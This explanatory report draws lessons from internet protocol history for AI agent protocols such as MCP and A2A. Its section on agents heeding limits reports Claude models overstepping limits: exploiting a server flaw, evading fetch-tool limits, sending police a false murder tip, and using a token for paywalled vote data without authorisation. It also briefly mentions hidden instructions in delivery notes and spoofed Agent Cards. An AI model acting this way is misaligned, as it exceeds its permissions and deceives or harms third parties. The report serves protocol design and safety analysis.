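# Lessons from internet protocol failures for designing protocols between AI agents

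## Hosts, agents and the protocols that connect them

A protocol is a shared set of rules for the format, order and handling of messages between systems. Internet protocols let computers of different makes and owners exchange data without prior arrangement. Since late 2024, technology companies have also published protocols that AI agents use to reach data and services, and to hand work to agents that other firms run. An agent is software built on an AI model that plans, uses tools and reacts to results with little human direction. It works for a principal, the person or organisation that gave it the task.

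Like the internet's engineers, people who design agent protocols write rules for machines that belong to somebody else.

### One request across the internet

Suppose a person in Nairobi uses a laptop to open a web page from a shop in Oslo. The laptop and the shop's server are both hosts, meaning computers that send and receive data over the internet. The laptop has the shop's name, shop.example, and needs the server's Internet Protocol (IP) address, the number the network uses to deliver data. The Domain Name System (DNS) is the distributed directory that maps names to addresses. The laptop sends the name to a resolver, which the user's internet provider usually runs, and the resolver works through the name from right to left. A root server refers it to the servers for ".example", those refer it to the shop's own name server, and that server returns the address.

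The laptop then opens a connection using the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP). It sends a starting sequence number. The server acknowledges that number and sends its own, which the laptop acknowledges. After this, each side numbers the bytes it sends, the receiver acknowledges what has arrived, and the sender retransmits anything that goes unacknowledged for too long. TCP does this because IP, the layer underneath, carries data in packets that can go missing, arrive twice or arrive out of order. Each packet is a small block of data that begins with a source address and a destination address.

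The packets pass through routers on the way to Oslo, which read the destination address and forward each packet one step further. The path usually crosses several autonomous systems, each a network or group of networks that is run by one operator and exchanges routes with others. These systems use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to each other which addresses they can reach, and each operator's routers choose among the routes that neighbours have announced. A router needs only the destination address to forward a packet, so a packet with a false source address will often still arrive. BGP alone also gives a router no way to check that a neighbour's announcement is true.

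In BLOG@CACM's *What Lessons Can We Learn from the Internet for AI/ML Evolution?*, Vinton Cerf, who co-designed TCP, and Mallik Tatipamula of Ericsson credit much of the internet's success to a simple core that delivers packets and leaves the intelligence to the edge. They also stress that no single company or government controls TCP/IP. Registries manage domain names and blocks of addresses, but they do not run the hosts. Whoever operates a host chooses its software and can change or remove any behaviour that a protocol prescribes. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the open body that maintains most internet protocols, publishes them in documents called RFCs but cannot compel anyone to follow them, so a new rule takes effect only to the extent that operators install software that obeys it.

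### What the early design assumed about its users

The internet grew out of the ARPANET, a US Defense Department network that began operating in late 1969 to share computers between research sites. TCP and IP reached their standard form in 1981, and the ARPANET completed its switch to them on January 1, 1983. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) describes the users of that period as a small, closed and mostly academic group who trusted one another. Home access seemed implausible to them, and strong security seemed both impractical and unwelcome. The paper quotes one text of the time that objects to scholars having to build "walls as high as the sky". Many hosts kept lists of other machines whose users could log in without a password.

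In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself from machine to machine. The Morris worm disabled more than 6,000 computers, perhaps a tenth of all those connected. It got in through bugs in mail and user-lookup software, weak passwords, and computers' lists of trusted machines. It didn't need to break the rules of TCP or IP, which carried its packets like any others. The worm ended the belief that good behavior among researchers could protect a network of that size.

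Steve Bellovin's 1989 paper on the security of TCP/IP was about the protocols themselves, including flaws that would remain even if every programmer implemented them correctly. The best-known attack uses the three-message opening described above. An attacker sends the first message to a target, with the source field set to the address of a machine the target trusts. The target's reply, which contains its starting sequence number, goes to the trusted machine, so the attacker never sees it. But many systems of the time chose those numbers predictably. The attacker can guess the number, acknowledge it and send a command, provided the trusted machine does not reset the connection first. The target then runs the command without asking for a password.

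A host uses the source address of a message to know where to send its reply. Operators had also come to use the address for authentication (establishing who sent the message), which IP has no mechanism to support. This error did little harm while everyone on the network knew everyone else, but it became a serious problem in the 1990s, when the World Wide Web brought in the general public and commerce.

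### One task between agents

Most discussion of agent protocols now concerns two protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, gives agents a standard way to reach tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, lets agents find each other, delegate tasks and return results. A single job can use both. Delegation means passing some of a principal's permissions to an agent, which may pass part of them on.

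Take a furniture maker in Dijon whose employee types an instruction to the firm's agent: get forty chairs to a customer in Lyon by Friday. The agent has to check the stock, and the stock database sits behind an MCP server, a small program that exposes tools. A connector inside the agent's application, the client, talks to that server. (MCP's documents call the application a "host", which has nothing to do with hosts in the internet sense.)

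Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out the exchange. The client first sends a `tools/list` request, and the server returns the name of each tool, a description in ordinary language and a schema for its arguments. The application passes the list to the model, the model selects a tool, and the client sends a call such as this one:

```
{ "jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
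    "name": "check_stock",
    "arguments": { "item": "chair-114", "quantity": 40 },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo":
        { "name": "dispatch-agent", "version": "1.0" },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {} } } }
```

The outer layer is JSON-RPC, a general format for calling a function on another machine. The `_meta` block contains the protocol version and what the client can handle. Every request must repeat both because the July 2026 version of MCP removed sessions. Each request now carries everything the server needs to process it, much as each IP packet carries its own addresses. The server returns text, structured data or both, with a flag for errors. If an argument is wrong, the error message normally goes back to the model, which can correct the call and try again. If the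 tool needs more input from the user, the server returns a request for it and the client repeats the call with the answer attached.

Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) describes the client's name in that message as self-reported and unverified, suitable for display and logging, and advises against basing security decisions on it. Establishing what a sender is permitted to do, which is called authorization, requires a separate mechanism, and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes that mechanism optional. When an operator uses it over the web, an authorization server issues an access token, the client attaches the token to every request, and the MCP server must check that the token is valid and meant for that server.

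Much of the remaining protection depends on whoever writes the software. The tools specification says MCP servers must validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs, but it sets no rate and prescribes no method. It says only that clients "should" ask the user to confirm sensitive operations and check results before the model receives them. In standards documents, "should" marks a recommendation that implementers may depart from for good reason. A draft of the specification on the official Model Context Protocol site states that the protocol itself cannot enforce its principles on consent, privacy and tool safety.

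The chairs are in stock, so the furniture maker's agent now needs a lorry. A haulage company in Lyon runs its own agent. Under A2A, that agent publishes an Agent Card, a file at a fixed path on the company's website. The card gives the agent's name and provider, the addresses where it accepts messages, the ways a client can authenticate, and a list of skills with descriptions and example prompts (Rijo, 2026, *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*). The furniture maker's agent reads the card, authenticates by one of the listed methods and sends a message. The message has an identifier, a role and one or more parts, which hold text, files or structured data. Here, a single part might read "Collect 40 chairs in Dijon and deliver them to Lyon by Friday".

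The haulier's agent can answer at once or open a task, which is a unit of work with an identifier the client can use to track it. A task begins as submitted, moves to working, and ends as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. It can also pause until the client supplies more information or a credential. The task's output, such as a booking confirmation, comes back as an artifact. The protocol treats the remote agent as opaque, so the client cannot see its tools, memory, model or plans (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The haulier's agent might therefore subcontract the job to a third agent without the furniture maker knowing.

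A2A leaves large gaps for implementers too. The haulier may sign its card cryptographically, which lets a client detect tampering, but the client must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key with the work (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*, part 2). Neither protocol can verify that the haulier has a lorry free on Friday. Payment needs a separate protocol. A2A also has no standard registry of agents and no fixed vocabulary for skills, so finding a suitable agent is much less exact than finding a host. *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares it to using a search engine: DNS resolves an exact name to an address, whereas agent discovery has to rank candidates against what the user wants, and two weather agents may return contradictory forecasts.

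### How far the comparison holds

Bucknall and colleagues compare the two families of protocols, mostly using MCP as their example of an agent protocol. Both solve an interoperability problem. TCP/IP gave different kinds of computers a common format. Before MCP, every pairing of agent and tool could need its own connector. Both have network effects, so each new adopter makes the protocol more useful to the others. Adoption is voluntary in both cases. A central group approves the specification, but outsiders implement it and can deviate from it.

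The origins differ. Public money, chiefly from the US Defense Department, paid for the early internet, while companies have paid for nearly all the agent protocols in use and may regard them as commercial assets. (MCP and A2A now both belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, or AAIF, a Linux Foundation body that firms including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google set up.)

The other difference is speed. Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of over 70,000 potential MCP servers about 15 months after the protocol's launch, and estimate that the internet took roughly two decades to reach as many hosts. The worm infected 6,000 machines, a tenth of the total, which implies some 60,000 hosts in 1988 and fits that estimate. The MCP count comes from *How are AI agents used?* by Stein (2026), who collected 73,338 candidates from public code repositories and registries and kept 19,388 after removing duplicates,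 unpopular entries and things that were not MCP servers with clearly described tools. These are published programs, which may each run on many machines or none, and the count leaves out private servers. The MCP and internet figures therefore measure different things, but the difference in pace is large enough to hold anyway.

More recent figures show heavy use by developers. In July 2026 Model Context Protocol (2026) reported close to half a billion downloads a month across its main software development kits, the packages programmers use to build clients and servers. Downloads include repeated and automated installations, so they don't measure the number of users. The available figures for A2A are mostly counts of supporters. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) lists more than 150 backing organisations and built-in support in the cloud services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft. But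 backing a protocol commits a firm to little, and a caption in Rijo's November 2026 article puts actual use at only 5 of 22 AI firms.

Agents' use of their connections is also changing. Stein sorted tools by whether they read data, analyse it or alter something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. Tools that alter things accounted for 27% of downloads in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026.

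Ordinary network software handles a packet by fixed rules, but an agent's response depends on how a model interprets text that a stranger may have written. This may be the hardest difference for a protocol designer to deal with. Bucknall and colleagues add that developers update the models every few months, so the weaknesses an attacker can exploit keep shifting. People's susceptibility to scams changes far more slowly. Updates can also remove a weakness without any change to the protocol, so it is hard to predict whether the risk that remains after protocol-level defences will rise or fall.

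Three kinds of failure in the internet's history have close counterparts among agents. The first is overload, in which senders that each behave reasonably together put more traffic on a shared path than it can carry. Agents that automatically retry failed calls can overload a shared tool in the same way. The second is false claims, such as forged source addresses and false BGP routes. Ghumare describes an A2A version in which an attacker copies a trusted Agent Card and changes only the address to which clients send their work. The third is failure to adopt available fixes. The IETF had published a standard for encrypted web traffic by 2000, yet Bucknall and colleagues note that half of the most popular websites still defaulted to unencrypted connections in 2017. For agents, signed Agent Cards and MCP authorization are already available but optional.

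## Deciding which behaviour a protocol rule can constrain

A protocol rule changes behaviour only if the people who run the software have a reason to obey it or others can stop them from breaking it. The first design task is therefore to list what participants might do wrong and ask whether a rule could constrain each one. Some will need a contract, a payment or a law.

Suppose 20 firms, including the Dijon furniture maker, each use one agent to book lorries through a shared freight-booking service. The service can handle 100 requests a second, so the firms agree that no agent will send more than five a second. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls this arrangement federated governance, where several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules and none controls the whole. It falls between systems that one organisation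 governs alone and open environments with no central authority. Misaligned incentives become a source of failure once several organisations are involved.

Agents may exceed five requests a second for different reasons. One firm's software might have a bug that resends a request whenever the reply is slow. The operator gains nothing from the bug and will probably fix it once told, so a clear rule and a useful error message may be enough. Another firm might set its agent to 15 requests a second on purpose, to reach the cheap lorries first. This operator is selfish but wants the service to keep working, and will obey once cheating no longer gives it an advantage. A malicious participant may want the service to fail, perhaps because it runs a rival service. Losing access means little to an attacker who can return under another name, so the service has to limit the damage any one participant can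 do.

Selfishness alone can undo the agreement. If one firm sends 15 requests a second and the other 19 send five each, the total is 110. If the service drops the excess at random and nobody retries, about 91% of requests get through, so the rule-breaker completes 13.6 a second and each of the others drops from five to about 4.5. If all 20 firms then copy the rule-breaker, the service receives 300 requests a second, and each firm is back to completing five while its other ten fail. A firm that then returned to the agreed limit would complete only 1.7 a second.

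### Which part of the system should do the work

The designer also has to decide where in the system to put each function. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, the internet's best-known guidance on this, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argue that the network cannot completely provide a function that needs knowledge only the applications at the two ends have. A partial version inside the network may still be worth having, but only to improve performance.

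"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" uses moving a file from computer A to computer B as its main example. The disk may misread the file, software may garble it while copying, the network may lose a packet, or either machine may crash halfway. A network that checks every packet catches only its own errors. The solution is to store a checksum, a short number computed from the contents, with the file. Computer B writes the file to disk, reads it back, recomputes the checksum and sends the result to A. If it differs from the stored checksum, the program tries again. This catches errors from every step, and a careful application needs it however reliable the network is.

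Programmers at MIT assumed that their network transmitted data reliably because it checked packets on each hop between gateways, the machines that joined its parts. But nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time it corrupted source files of an operating system. The owners had to compare the files with old printed listings by hand.

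The network's own reliability still matters. If it loses one message in a hundred, a file of 100 messages arrives whole about 37% of the time, and a file of 1,000 messages about once in 23,000 attempts. Some low-overhead retransmission along the way makes the transfer practical, but the final check is still necessary.

Two of the paper's other examples apply almost directly to agents. The ARPANET sent an acknowledgement whenever it delivered a message, but this was of little use to applications, which needed confirmation that the receiving host had acted on the message. Similarly, the haulier's agent can mark an A2A task as completed, but only somebody in Lyon can confirm that forty chairs arrived. The other example concerns duplicates. A network can discard copies that it made itself, but if an application times out and sends a new request, the network treats the two requests as different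 messages. An agent that retries a slow booking could therefore hire two lorries. The freight service can prevent this if the agent puts the same booking reference on both attempts.

Both ends want the same result in the file transfer, but not under the five-request limit. The sending agent knows best which of its requests can wait, but its operator has a reason to cheat. In *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, Moors treats trust as an important criterion for deciding where a function should go. For the freight service, this suggests asking agents to slow down but also enabling the service to refuse requests. For congestion control, the internet relied heavily on senders to cooperate by lowering their rate when a shared path was overloaded.

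### Designing for parties whose interests conflict

By 2002 the internet's users and operators no longer shared a common purpose. *Tussle in Cyberspace* (Clark, Wroclawski and colleagues, 2002) calls the continuing contest among them "tussle". Internet providers, for instance, must connect to one another while competing for the same customers. Some interests are directly opposed, but many are only different. For example, a user wants to send data and a provider wants to be paid for carrying it, so they can reach a deal.

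The paper argues that people will break or bypass a design that dictates one result, so designers should let outcomes vary from place to place and let the parties choose whom they deal with. It also recommends keeping a disputed function separate from everything else. Domain names, for example, both identify machines and express trademarks, so trademark disputes affect the naming system. Engineers avoided a similar problem by giving packets an explicit field for the quality of service wanted. If networks had inferred this from the type of application, users would have had a reason to disguise one application as another. Similarly, if the freight service gives priority to perishable loads, agents will have a reason to describe chairs as fruit. If it sold priority as a separate option, they would not have that reason to misdescribe their cargo.

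Another of their examples is source routing, which lets a sender choose which networks its packets cross. Providers disliked it because it overrode their business arrangements and brought them no income, and it did not work well in practice. Clark and colleagues conclude that a design for source routing has to include a way to pay the provider.

They also discuss requiring firewalls and other devices to reveal any limits they impose on traffic. They see no obvious way to enforce this, "so it becomes a courtesy, not a real requirement". Many rules in agent protocols have the same status, including MCP's advice that clients ask users to confirm sensitive operations.

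Clark and colleagues still consider the end-to-end argument valid, mainly because a simple network lets people launch new applications without permission, but they accept that distrust leads users to put firewalls in the path. A designer can use the 1984 paper to work out where a function can succeed and the 2002 paper to predict who will resist it.

### Five questions to ask of a rule

The following questions turn these arguments into a check on a single rule. They are a working summary and not an established framework.

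1. **Can others observe a breach?** The freight service can count requests. It cannot see whether a haulier's agent later sold a customer's address.
2. **Can they attribute it?** A count for each firm is useless if one firm can send requests in another's name or open ten accounts.
3. **Can someone withhold a benefit from the violator?** The service can refuse bookings. It must also be willing to, which is less certain if the violator is its largest customer.
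4. **Does following the rule pay a participant who follows it alone?** Checking a file's checksum does. Staying at five requests a second does not. Nor, for the most part, does filtering false routes from one's own customers, since the main beneficiaries are other networks.
5. **Does the rule work in partial deployment, when some participants follow it and others do not?** Booking references prevent duplicates for each firm that uses them. But if only 12 of the 20 firms sign their requests, the service cannot refuse unsigned ones without turning away eight customers.

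A protocol rule needs little enforcement if following it benefits the participants. If they gain by breaking it, someone has to detect violations, trace them to their source and penalize the violator. Without either incentives or enforcement, a rule can still help participants who would otherwise make mistakes, but it will not restrain selfish or malicious ones.

### A request to crawlers

The web has relied on one such request for three decades. A crawler is a program that fetches web pages automatically, for a search engine or, more recently, to supply AI models. A site can publish a file named robots.txt that lists the pages crawlers should leave alone. Martijn Koster proposed the format in 1994, when crawlers were overloading web servers. It remained an informal convention until the IETF published it as RFC 9309 in September 2022. A short file might read:

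```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /archive/

User-agent: *
Disallow: /private/
```

This is a request for ExampleBot to skip everything under `/archive/` and for every other crawler to skip `/private/`. Under RFC 9309, a crawler that finds no robots.txt file may fetch anything, while one that meets a server error must assume that the whole site is off limits. The crawler applies all of these rules itself. The standard requests that crawlers honour the rules and states that they are not a form of access authorization. The file is also public, so an owner who lists a private directory shows hostile visitors where to look.

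Search engines had good reason to comply with robots.txt, because they needed the goodwill of site owners, who admitted crawlers in return for the visitors that search results brought. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, describe robots.txt as an honour system and argue that AI has broken that exchange. According to a figure they cite from Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for websites, by mid-2025 Anthropic's crawler was fetching 73,000 pages for every visitor it sent back.

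Measurements from 2025 show that bots comply unevenly with robots.txt. In *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, Taein Kim and colleagues varied the robots.txt instructions on their own institution's sites and followed 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. Bots complied less with stricter instructions, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots, reported that the share of AI bot requests ignoring robots.txt rose from about 3% in late 2024 to about 13% in the second quarter of 2025. TollBit has a commercial interest in the problem and Kim's team studied one institution, so neither result gives a rate for the whole web.

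Robots.txt does well on partial deployment because one site and one obedient crawler can benefit from it even if nobody else uses it. This helps to explain its spread. A site can also see forbidden requests in its logs. Attribution is much weaker, because a crawler states its own name and any program can copy that name. The file itself gives the owner no way to withhold access, so an owner who wants to block a crawler has to use another tool.

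The IETF's AI Preferences group is now extending this approach by developing a way for publishers to state, through robots.txt or HTTP, whether AI developers may use their content for training and other purposes. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, notes that the group leaves out enforcement, authentication of crawlers, and checking whether an AI system respected the preference. A separate IETF group, Web Bot Auth, is working on cryptographic identification of crawlers. Even if crawlers were identified, a publisher would struggle to observe a breach, because its logs record who fetched a page but not whether the page ended up in a training set.

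Cloudflare has supplied some enforcement from outside the protocol. In July 2025 it began to block AI crawlers that lacked explicit permission, and it introduced a way to charge for each crawl. Bandara and colleagues put its share of global internet traffic at over 16%, which makes it a gatekeeper that many others depend on and that can refuse service to those who ignore a rule. But they object to blanket blocking, because they think an agent that fetches a page for a person should have the same access as that person, subject to rate limits. They propose a new file, agents.txt, and standard message headers in which an agent declares its identity, its principal and its intent. Sites would still need some way to verify those declarations, because a dishonest agent could lie to gain access.

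### Whether agents heed stated limits

A conventional crawler ignores robots.txt because its developer programmed it to or left out the check. With an agent, the model may also get around a limit that its operator wanted it to respect. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives examples from real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. Claude models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in their own fetch tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

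Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. In July the model came to a page about an unsolved murder and used a Philadelphia police form to say that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police system flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident.

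Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* that, without authorisation from any person, Claude requested a token and used it to query a dashboard of aggregate vote counts, which are normally sold for a fee. Claude did not reach or change any voter registration records.

These incidents were selected, with no count of how often Claude met a limit and stopped, so they are weak evidence of how often agents disobey. They do show that limits can fail in different ways. In Philadelphia, the operator's list of banned actions had a gap, whereas the fetch tool did impose limits and the model found a way around them. A designer should therefore be wary of any rule that bans specific actions and leaves the agent to judge the rest.

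Nothing in these cases suggests that the models intended harm. In September 2026 Anthropic reached a similar view of more serious incidents during cyberattack exercises, in which its models kept trying to solve their assigned task and never hid evidence. But Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was not a simulation. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to attack anything.

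An agent that overreaches in this way looks much like a selfish participant to the service receiving its requests, even if its operator never wanted the result. Refusing those requests can still work, because the operator can change the agent's instructions, tools or model. But the operator has to find out first, which took about two months in Philadelphia. A service that refuses an agent should also tell the operator why, through a channel that does not rely on the agent to relay the message.

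### Sorting the freight service's problems

The freight service's designers can now go through their own list.

| Unwanted behaviour | Can the service see it and trace it? | What could hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Sending more than five requests a second | Yes, if it knows which firm sent each one | Refusing the excess |
| Booking twice after a slow reply | Yes, if both attempts carry one reference | Ignoring the repeat |
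| Booking in another firm's name | Not from a self-reported name | Proof of identity with each request |
| Reserving lorries and then cancelling | Yes, but only afterwards | A deposit or cancellation fee |
| Understating the weight of a load | No, although the driver may notice | Inspection and a contract |
| Hiding instructions to other agents in a delivery note | Not reliably | Limits on what the receiving agent may do |
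| Selling customers' addresses | No | Contract and law |

The protocol's specification could easily include a ban on selling addresses. Honest operators would learn from it what their partners expect, but the customers would still need a contract or a court to get any remedy.

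## Getting senders to slow down when a shared service is overloaded

The arithmetic for the freight service left out retries, but most agents will retry a refused request. Suppose the 20 firms together send 110 new requests a second to a service that can handle 100, and each agent repeats a refused request one second later. The service receives 110 requests in the first second, 120 in the next and 700 in the sixtieth, although new requests exceed its capacity by only 10%.

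Slow replies can do more damage than refusals. If an agent gives up waiting and resends its request, the service may hold several copies of the same booking. If it receives three copies of each, a service that can process 100 requests a second, and does the full work on every copy, completes only about 33 different bookings a second. If each request carried a booking reference, the service could skip most of the repeated work, but it would still have to receive and recognise the copies.

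Internet engineers met this problem in the 1980s and answered it with congestion control.

### How retransmissions choked the early internet

John Nagle at Ford Aerospace gave the first clear warning of what could go wrong, in *Congestion Control in IP/TCP Internetworks* (Nagle, 1984). Ford's private TCP/IP network joined sites in Michigan, California and England over links with speeds from 1,200 to 10 million bits a second. It lacked the ARPANET's ample spare capacity and its ability to hold back a host that sent too much.

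As traffic grows, packets wait longer in the queues at gateways, so acknowledgements take longer too. A sudden load, such as the start of a large file transfer, can raise this delay faster than hosts update the timers that trigger retransmission. The hosts then retransmit packets that are still waiting in a queue. The copies lengthen the queues, which makes more timers run out. Eventually the gateways run out of memory and discard packets, which the hosts then have to send again. Nagle used the term congestion collapse for the resulting state, in which the links are full but carry mostly duplicates.

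Nagle's team pushed Ford's network into this state on purpose and found that it was stable. Each packet crossed the network several times, and useful throughput stayed at a small fraction of normal. More memory in the gateways would have delayed the collapse but made throughput even worse once it came, because longer queues give hosts time to send more copies of each packet.

The internet had the first of a series of congestion collapses in October 1986. *Congestion Avoidance and Control* (Jacobson, 1988) reports that throughput between Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory and UC Berkeley, 400 yards apart, fell from 32 kilobits per second to 40 bits per second. ESnet's *Unjamming the Information Superhighway and saving the Internet* gives the lower figure as 320 bits, which is 40 bytes, so one of the two figures probably has the wrong unit. Either way, throughput fell by at least 99%, and mail that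 had taken minutes took a day.

### Jacobson's remedy

Van Jacobson worked on the problem with Mike Karels of UC Berkeley. They started from a principle Jacobson called conservation of packets, under which a sender on a steadily running connection should put a new packet into the network only when an old one has left. The sender times its packets by the acknowledgements it receives. If the slowest link on the path carries ten packets a second, acknowledgements return at ten a second, so sending one packet for each acknowledgement matches the link's speed, which the sender doesn't need to know.

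A new connection has no acknowledgements to set its pace. Older software began by sending everything the receiver had room for, so a host on a fast local network could send eight packets into the ARPANET at 200 times the speed of the path. Jacobson and Karels added a congestion window, a limit on how many packets the sender may have unacknowledged. Under their slow start rule, the window begins at one packet and grows by one with each acknowledgement. Since every packet in the window produces an acknowledgement, the window doubles each round trip.

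A sender also breaks conservation if it retransmits a packet that is only late. The existing rule set the timer to twice the average round-trip time. Jacobson calculated that this could cope with a network at up to 30% of its capacity, because delays vary far more under heavier load. His replacement tracks the variation as well as the average:

```
error   = latest round-trip time - average
average = average + error / 8
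spread  = spread + (|error| - spread) / 4
timeout = average + 2 * spread
```

If round trips average 200 milliseconds and typically stray from that by 20, the sender waits 240 milliseconds before resending a packet. If they stray by 150, it waits 500. The old rule gives 400 in both cases, which is longer than necessary in the first and too short in the second. When the same packet times out repeatedly, the sender uses exponential backoff, increasing the wait exponentially, for example by doubling it each time. Jacobson believed that no slower increase would keep a network stable, though he acknowledged that in theory even exponential backoff fails with an unlimited number of users.

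With a better timer, a timeout usually means a lost packet. Fewer than 1% of packets were lost to damage in transit on most paths, so a loss usually meant a full queue somewhere. Jacobson therefore treated each timeout as a sign of congestion and had the sender halve its window. The cut has to be large because queues grow exponentially once leftover traffic from one interval adds to the load of the next. While packets are getting through, the sender adds about one packet to its window per round trip. It has to keep testing for room because no message tells it when another sender has finished. The increase is small because a network is easy to overload and slow to recover.

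After a loss, the sender uses both growth rules in turn. If the loss occurs at a window of 16 packets, the sender records half of that, 8, as its threshold and restarts at 1. The window doubles each round trip, reaching 8 after three, and then grows by one packet per round trip.

To test the system, Jacobson started four one-megabyte transfers over the same link, with settings he chose to provoke congestion. With the old software, 4,000 of the 11,000 packets were retransmissions. With the new version, 89 of 8,281 were retransmissions. The old transfers ran at 8, 5, 5 and 0.5 kilobytes a second and wasted about a quarter of the link's capacity. The new ones ran at 8, 8, 4.5 and 4.5 kilobytes a second and used all of it.

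### Why unequal senders move towards equal shares

Jacobson took the rule of raising the sending rate slowly and cutting it by a fraction from Raj Jain's group at Digital Equipment Corporation. *Analysis of the Increase and Decrease Algorithms for Congestion Avoidance* (Chiu and Jain, 1989) shows why this rule also makes senders' shares more equal. In its model, the shared resource sends every sender the same one-bit signal indicating whether it is overloaded. No sender knows the resource's capacity or how many other senders there are.

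Suppose two senders share a link with a capacity of 100 packets a second, one sending at 80 and the other at 10. Each raises its rate by 1 every round until the total exceeds 100, and then both halve their rates. They first overload the link after six rounds, at 86 and 16, and then every 25 rounds.

| Overload | Rates just before halving | Rates after halving | Gap after halving |
|---|---|---|---|
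| First | 86 and 16 | 43 and 8 | 35 |
| Second | 68 and 33 | 34 and 16.5 | 17.5 |
| Third | 59 and 41.5 | 29.5 and 20.75 | 8.75 |
| Fourth | 54.5 and 45.75 | 27.25 and 22.875 | 4.375 |

Adding the same amount to both rates leaves the gap unchanged, and halving both rates halves it. The gap starts at 70, so after *k* overloads it is 70/2<sup>k</sup>. If both senders instead subtracted 10 on overload, the gap would stay at 70. If they used multiplication for both increases and decreases, the first would always send eight times as much as the second.

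Chiu and Jain measure fairness as the square of the total rate, divided by the number of senders times the sum of the squared rates. Equal shares score 1. The senders in this example start at 0.62 and reach 0.99 by the fourth overload.

The argument assumes that every sender receives the signal at once, which Gorinsky and Vin (2002), in *Extended Analysis of Binary Adjustment Algorithms*, call unrealistic. A full queue may drop one sender's packet but not the other's. If the slower sender alone had halved its rate at the first overload, the rates would have been 86 and 8, further apart than at the start. A faster sender has more packets to lose, so it will usually cut its rate more often, but the shares even out less neatly than in the table. Jacobson's four transfers also ended up unequal, which he traced to two receivers that delayed their acknowledgements and so caused bursts of packets.

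### Why the fix spread

The usual explanation is that few implementations needed changing, a popular operating system included the new code, and whoever installed it benefited. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others.

Systems Approach's *How Congestion Control Saved the Internet* supports the first. Nothing inside the network had to change, and there were few operating systems to alter and few people who could alter them. Jain's original scheme would have needed a new bit in every packet header and changes to every gateway, whereas full gateways already discarded packets. This is an engineer's judgement in hindsight, without adoption figures, but it is plausible.

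The operating system was BSD Unix, from Berkeley. Jacobson's paper confirms that the code was in Berkeley's TCP by 1988, and *Congestion Avoidance and Control*, a set of NYU lecture notes, calls this probably the most important reason for its success. The notes also credit the timing, since the internet was visibly in trouble. Braden (1989), *Requirements for Internet Hosts*, then made slow start and congestion avoidance mandatory for TCP, as the IETF's *TCP Slow Start, Congestion Avoidance, Fast Retransmit, and Fast Recovery Algorithms* confirms.

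Installing the new software was only partly in an operator's own interest. In a test of a single connection, slow start raised throughput from 7 to 16 kilobytes a second, because the old software sent almost everything at least twice. That gave operators good reason to install it. But when four transfers ran at once, the fastest got 8 kilobytes a second with the old software, and none got more than that with the new. A sender that halves its rate also leaves room for others that do not. Self-interest therefore explains the adoption of slow start and better timers more easily than the adoption of the halving rule, and it probably helped that BSD supplied them all together.

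The fix reached the main software within about two years of the first collapse, far sooner than many security fixes reached the software that needed them. Congestion problems lasted longer, and a Systems Approach writer who joined the router maker Cisco in 1995 still heard customers describe catastrophic congestion.

Agent protocols may have a similar channel, because much MCP software depends on a few official development kits. If those kits correctly sent requests more slowly by default when a service was overloaded, most developers would get the behaviour without writing it.

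### Overload signals and retries for agents

Agents can often get a clearer signal than TCP did. HTTP, the web protocol that also carries much MCP and A2A traffic, has a status code for a client that has sent too many requests:

```
HTTP/1.1 429 Too Many Requests
Retry-After: 12
```

The second line means the client should wait 12 seconds. Many services also send rate-limit headers, which give the client's quota, the amount left and the time until it resets. A client can use these to slow down before the service refuses a request.

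Nagle favoured early warnings too. Ford's gateways sent a message called Source Quench when their memory was about half full, and the hosts then held back new data until ten acknowledgements had arrived. The hosts kept sending their own acknowledgements and retransmissions, since delaying those would have caused more retransmissions or broken the connection. The freight service could similarly delay new bookings first and exempt cancellations and final confirmations, which free capacity.

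Client software should respond to the overload signal itself instead of leaving the decision to the model. TCP handles congestion in the operating system, so a programmer writing a mail program does not have to think about it. MCP normally returns errors to the model, which helps it correct a bad argument in a tool call. But a model that learns of an overload might retry immediately or look for a workaround, as Claude did when it ran into the limits of its fetch tool.

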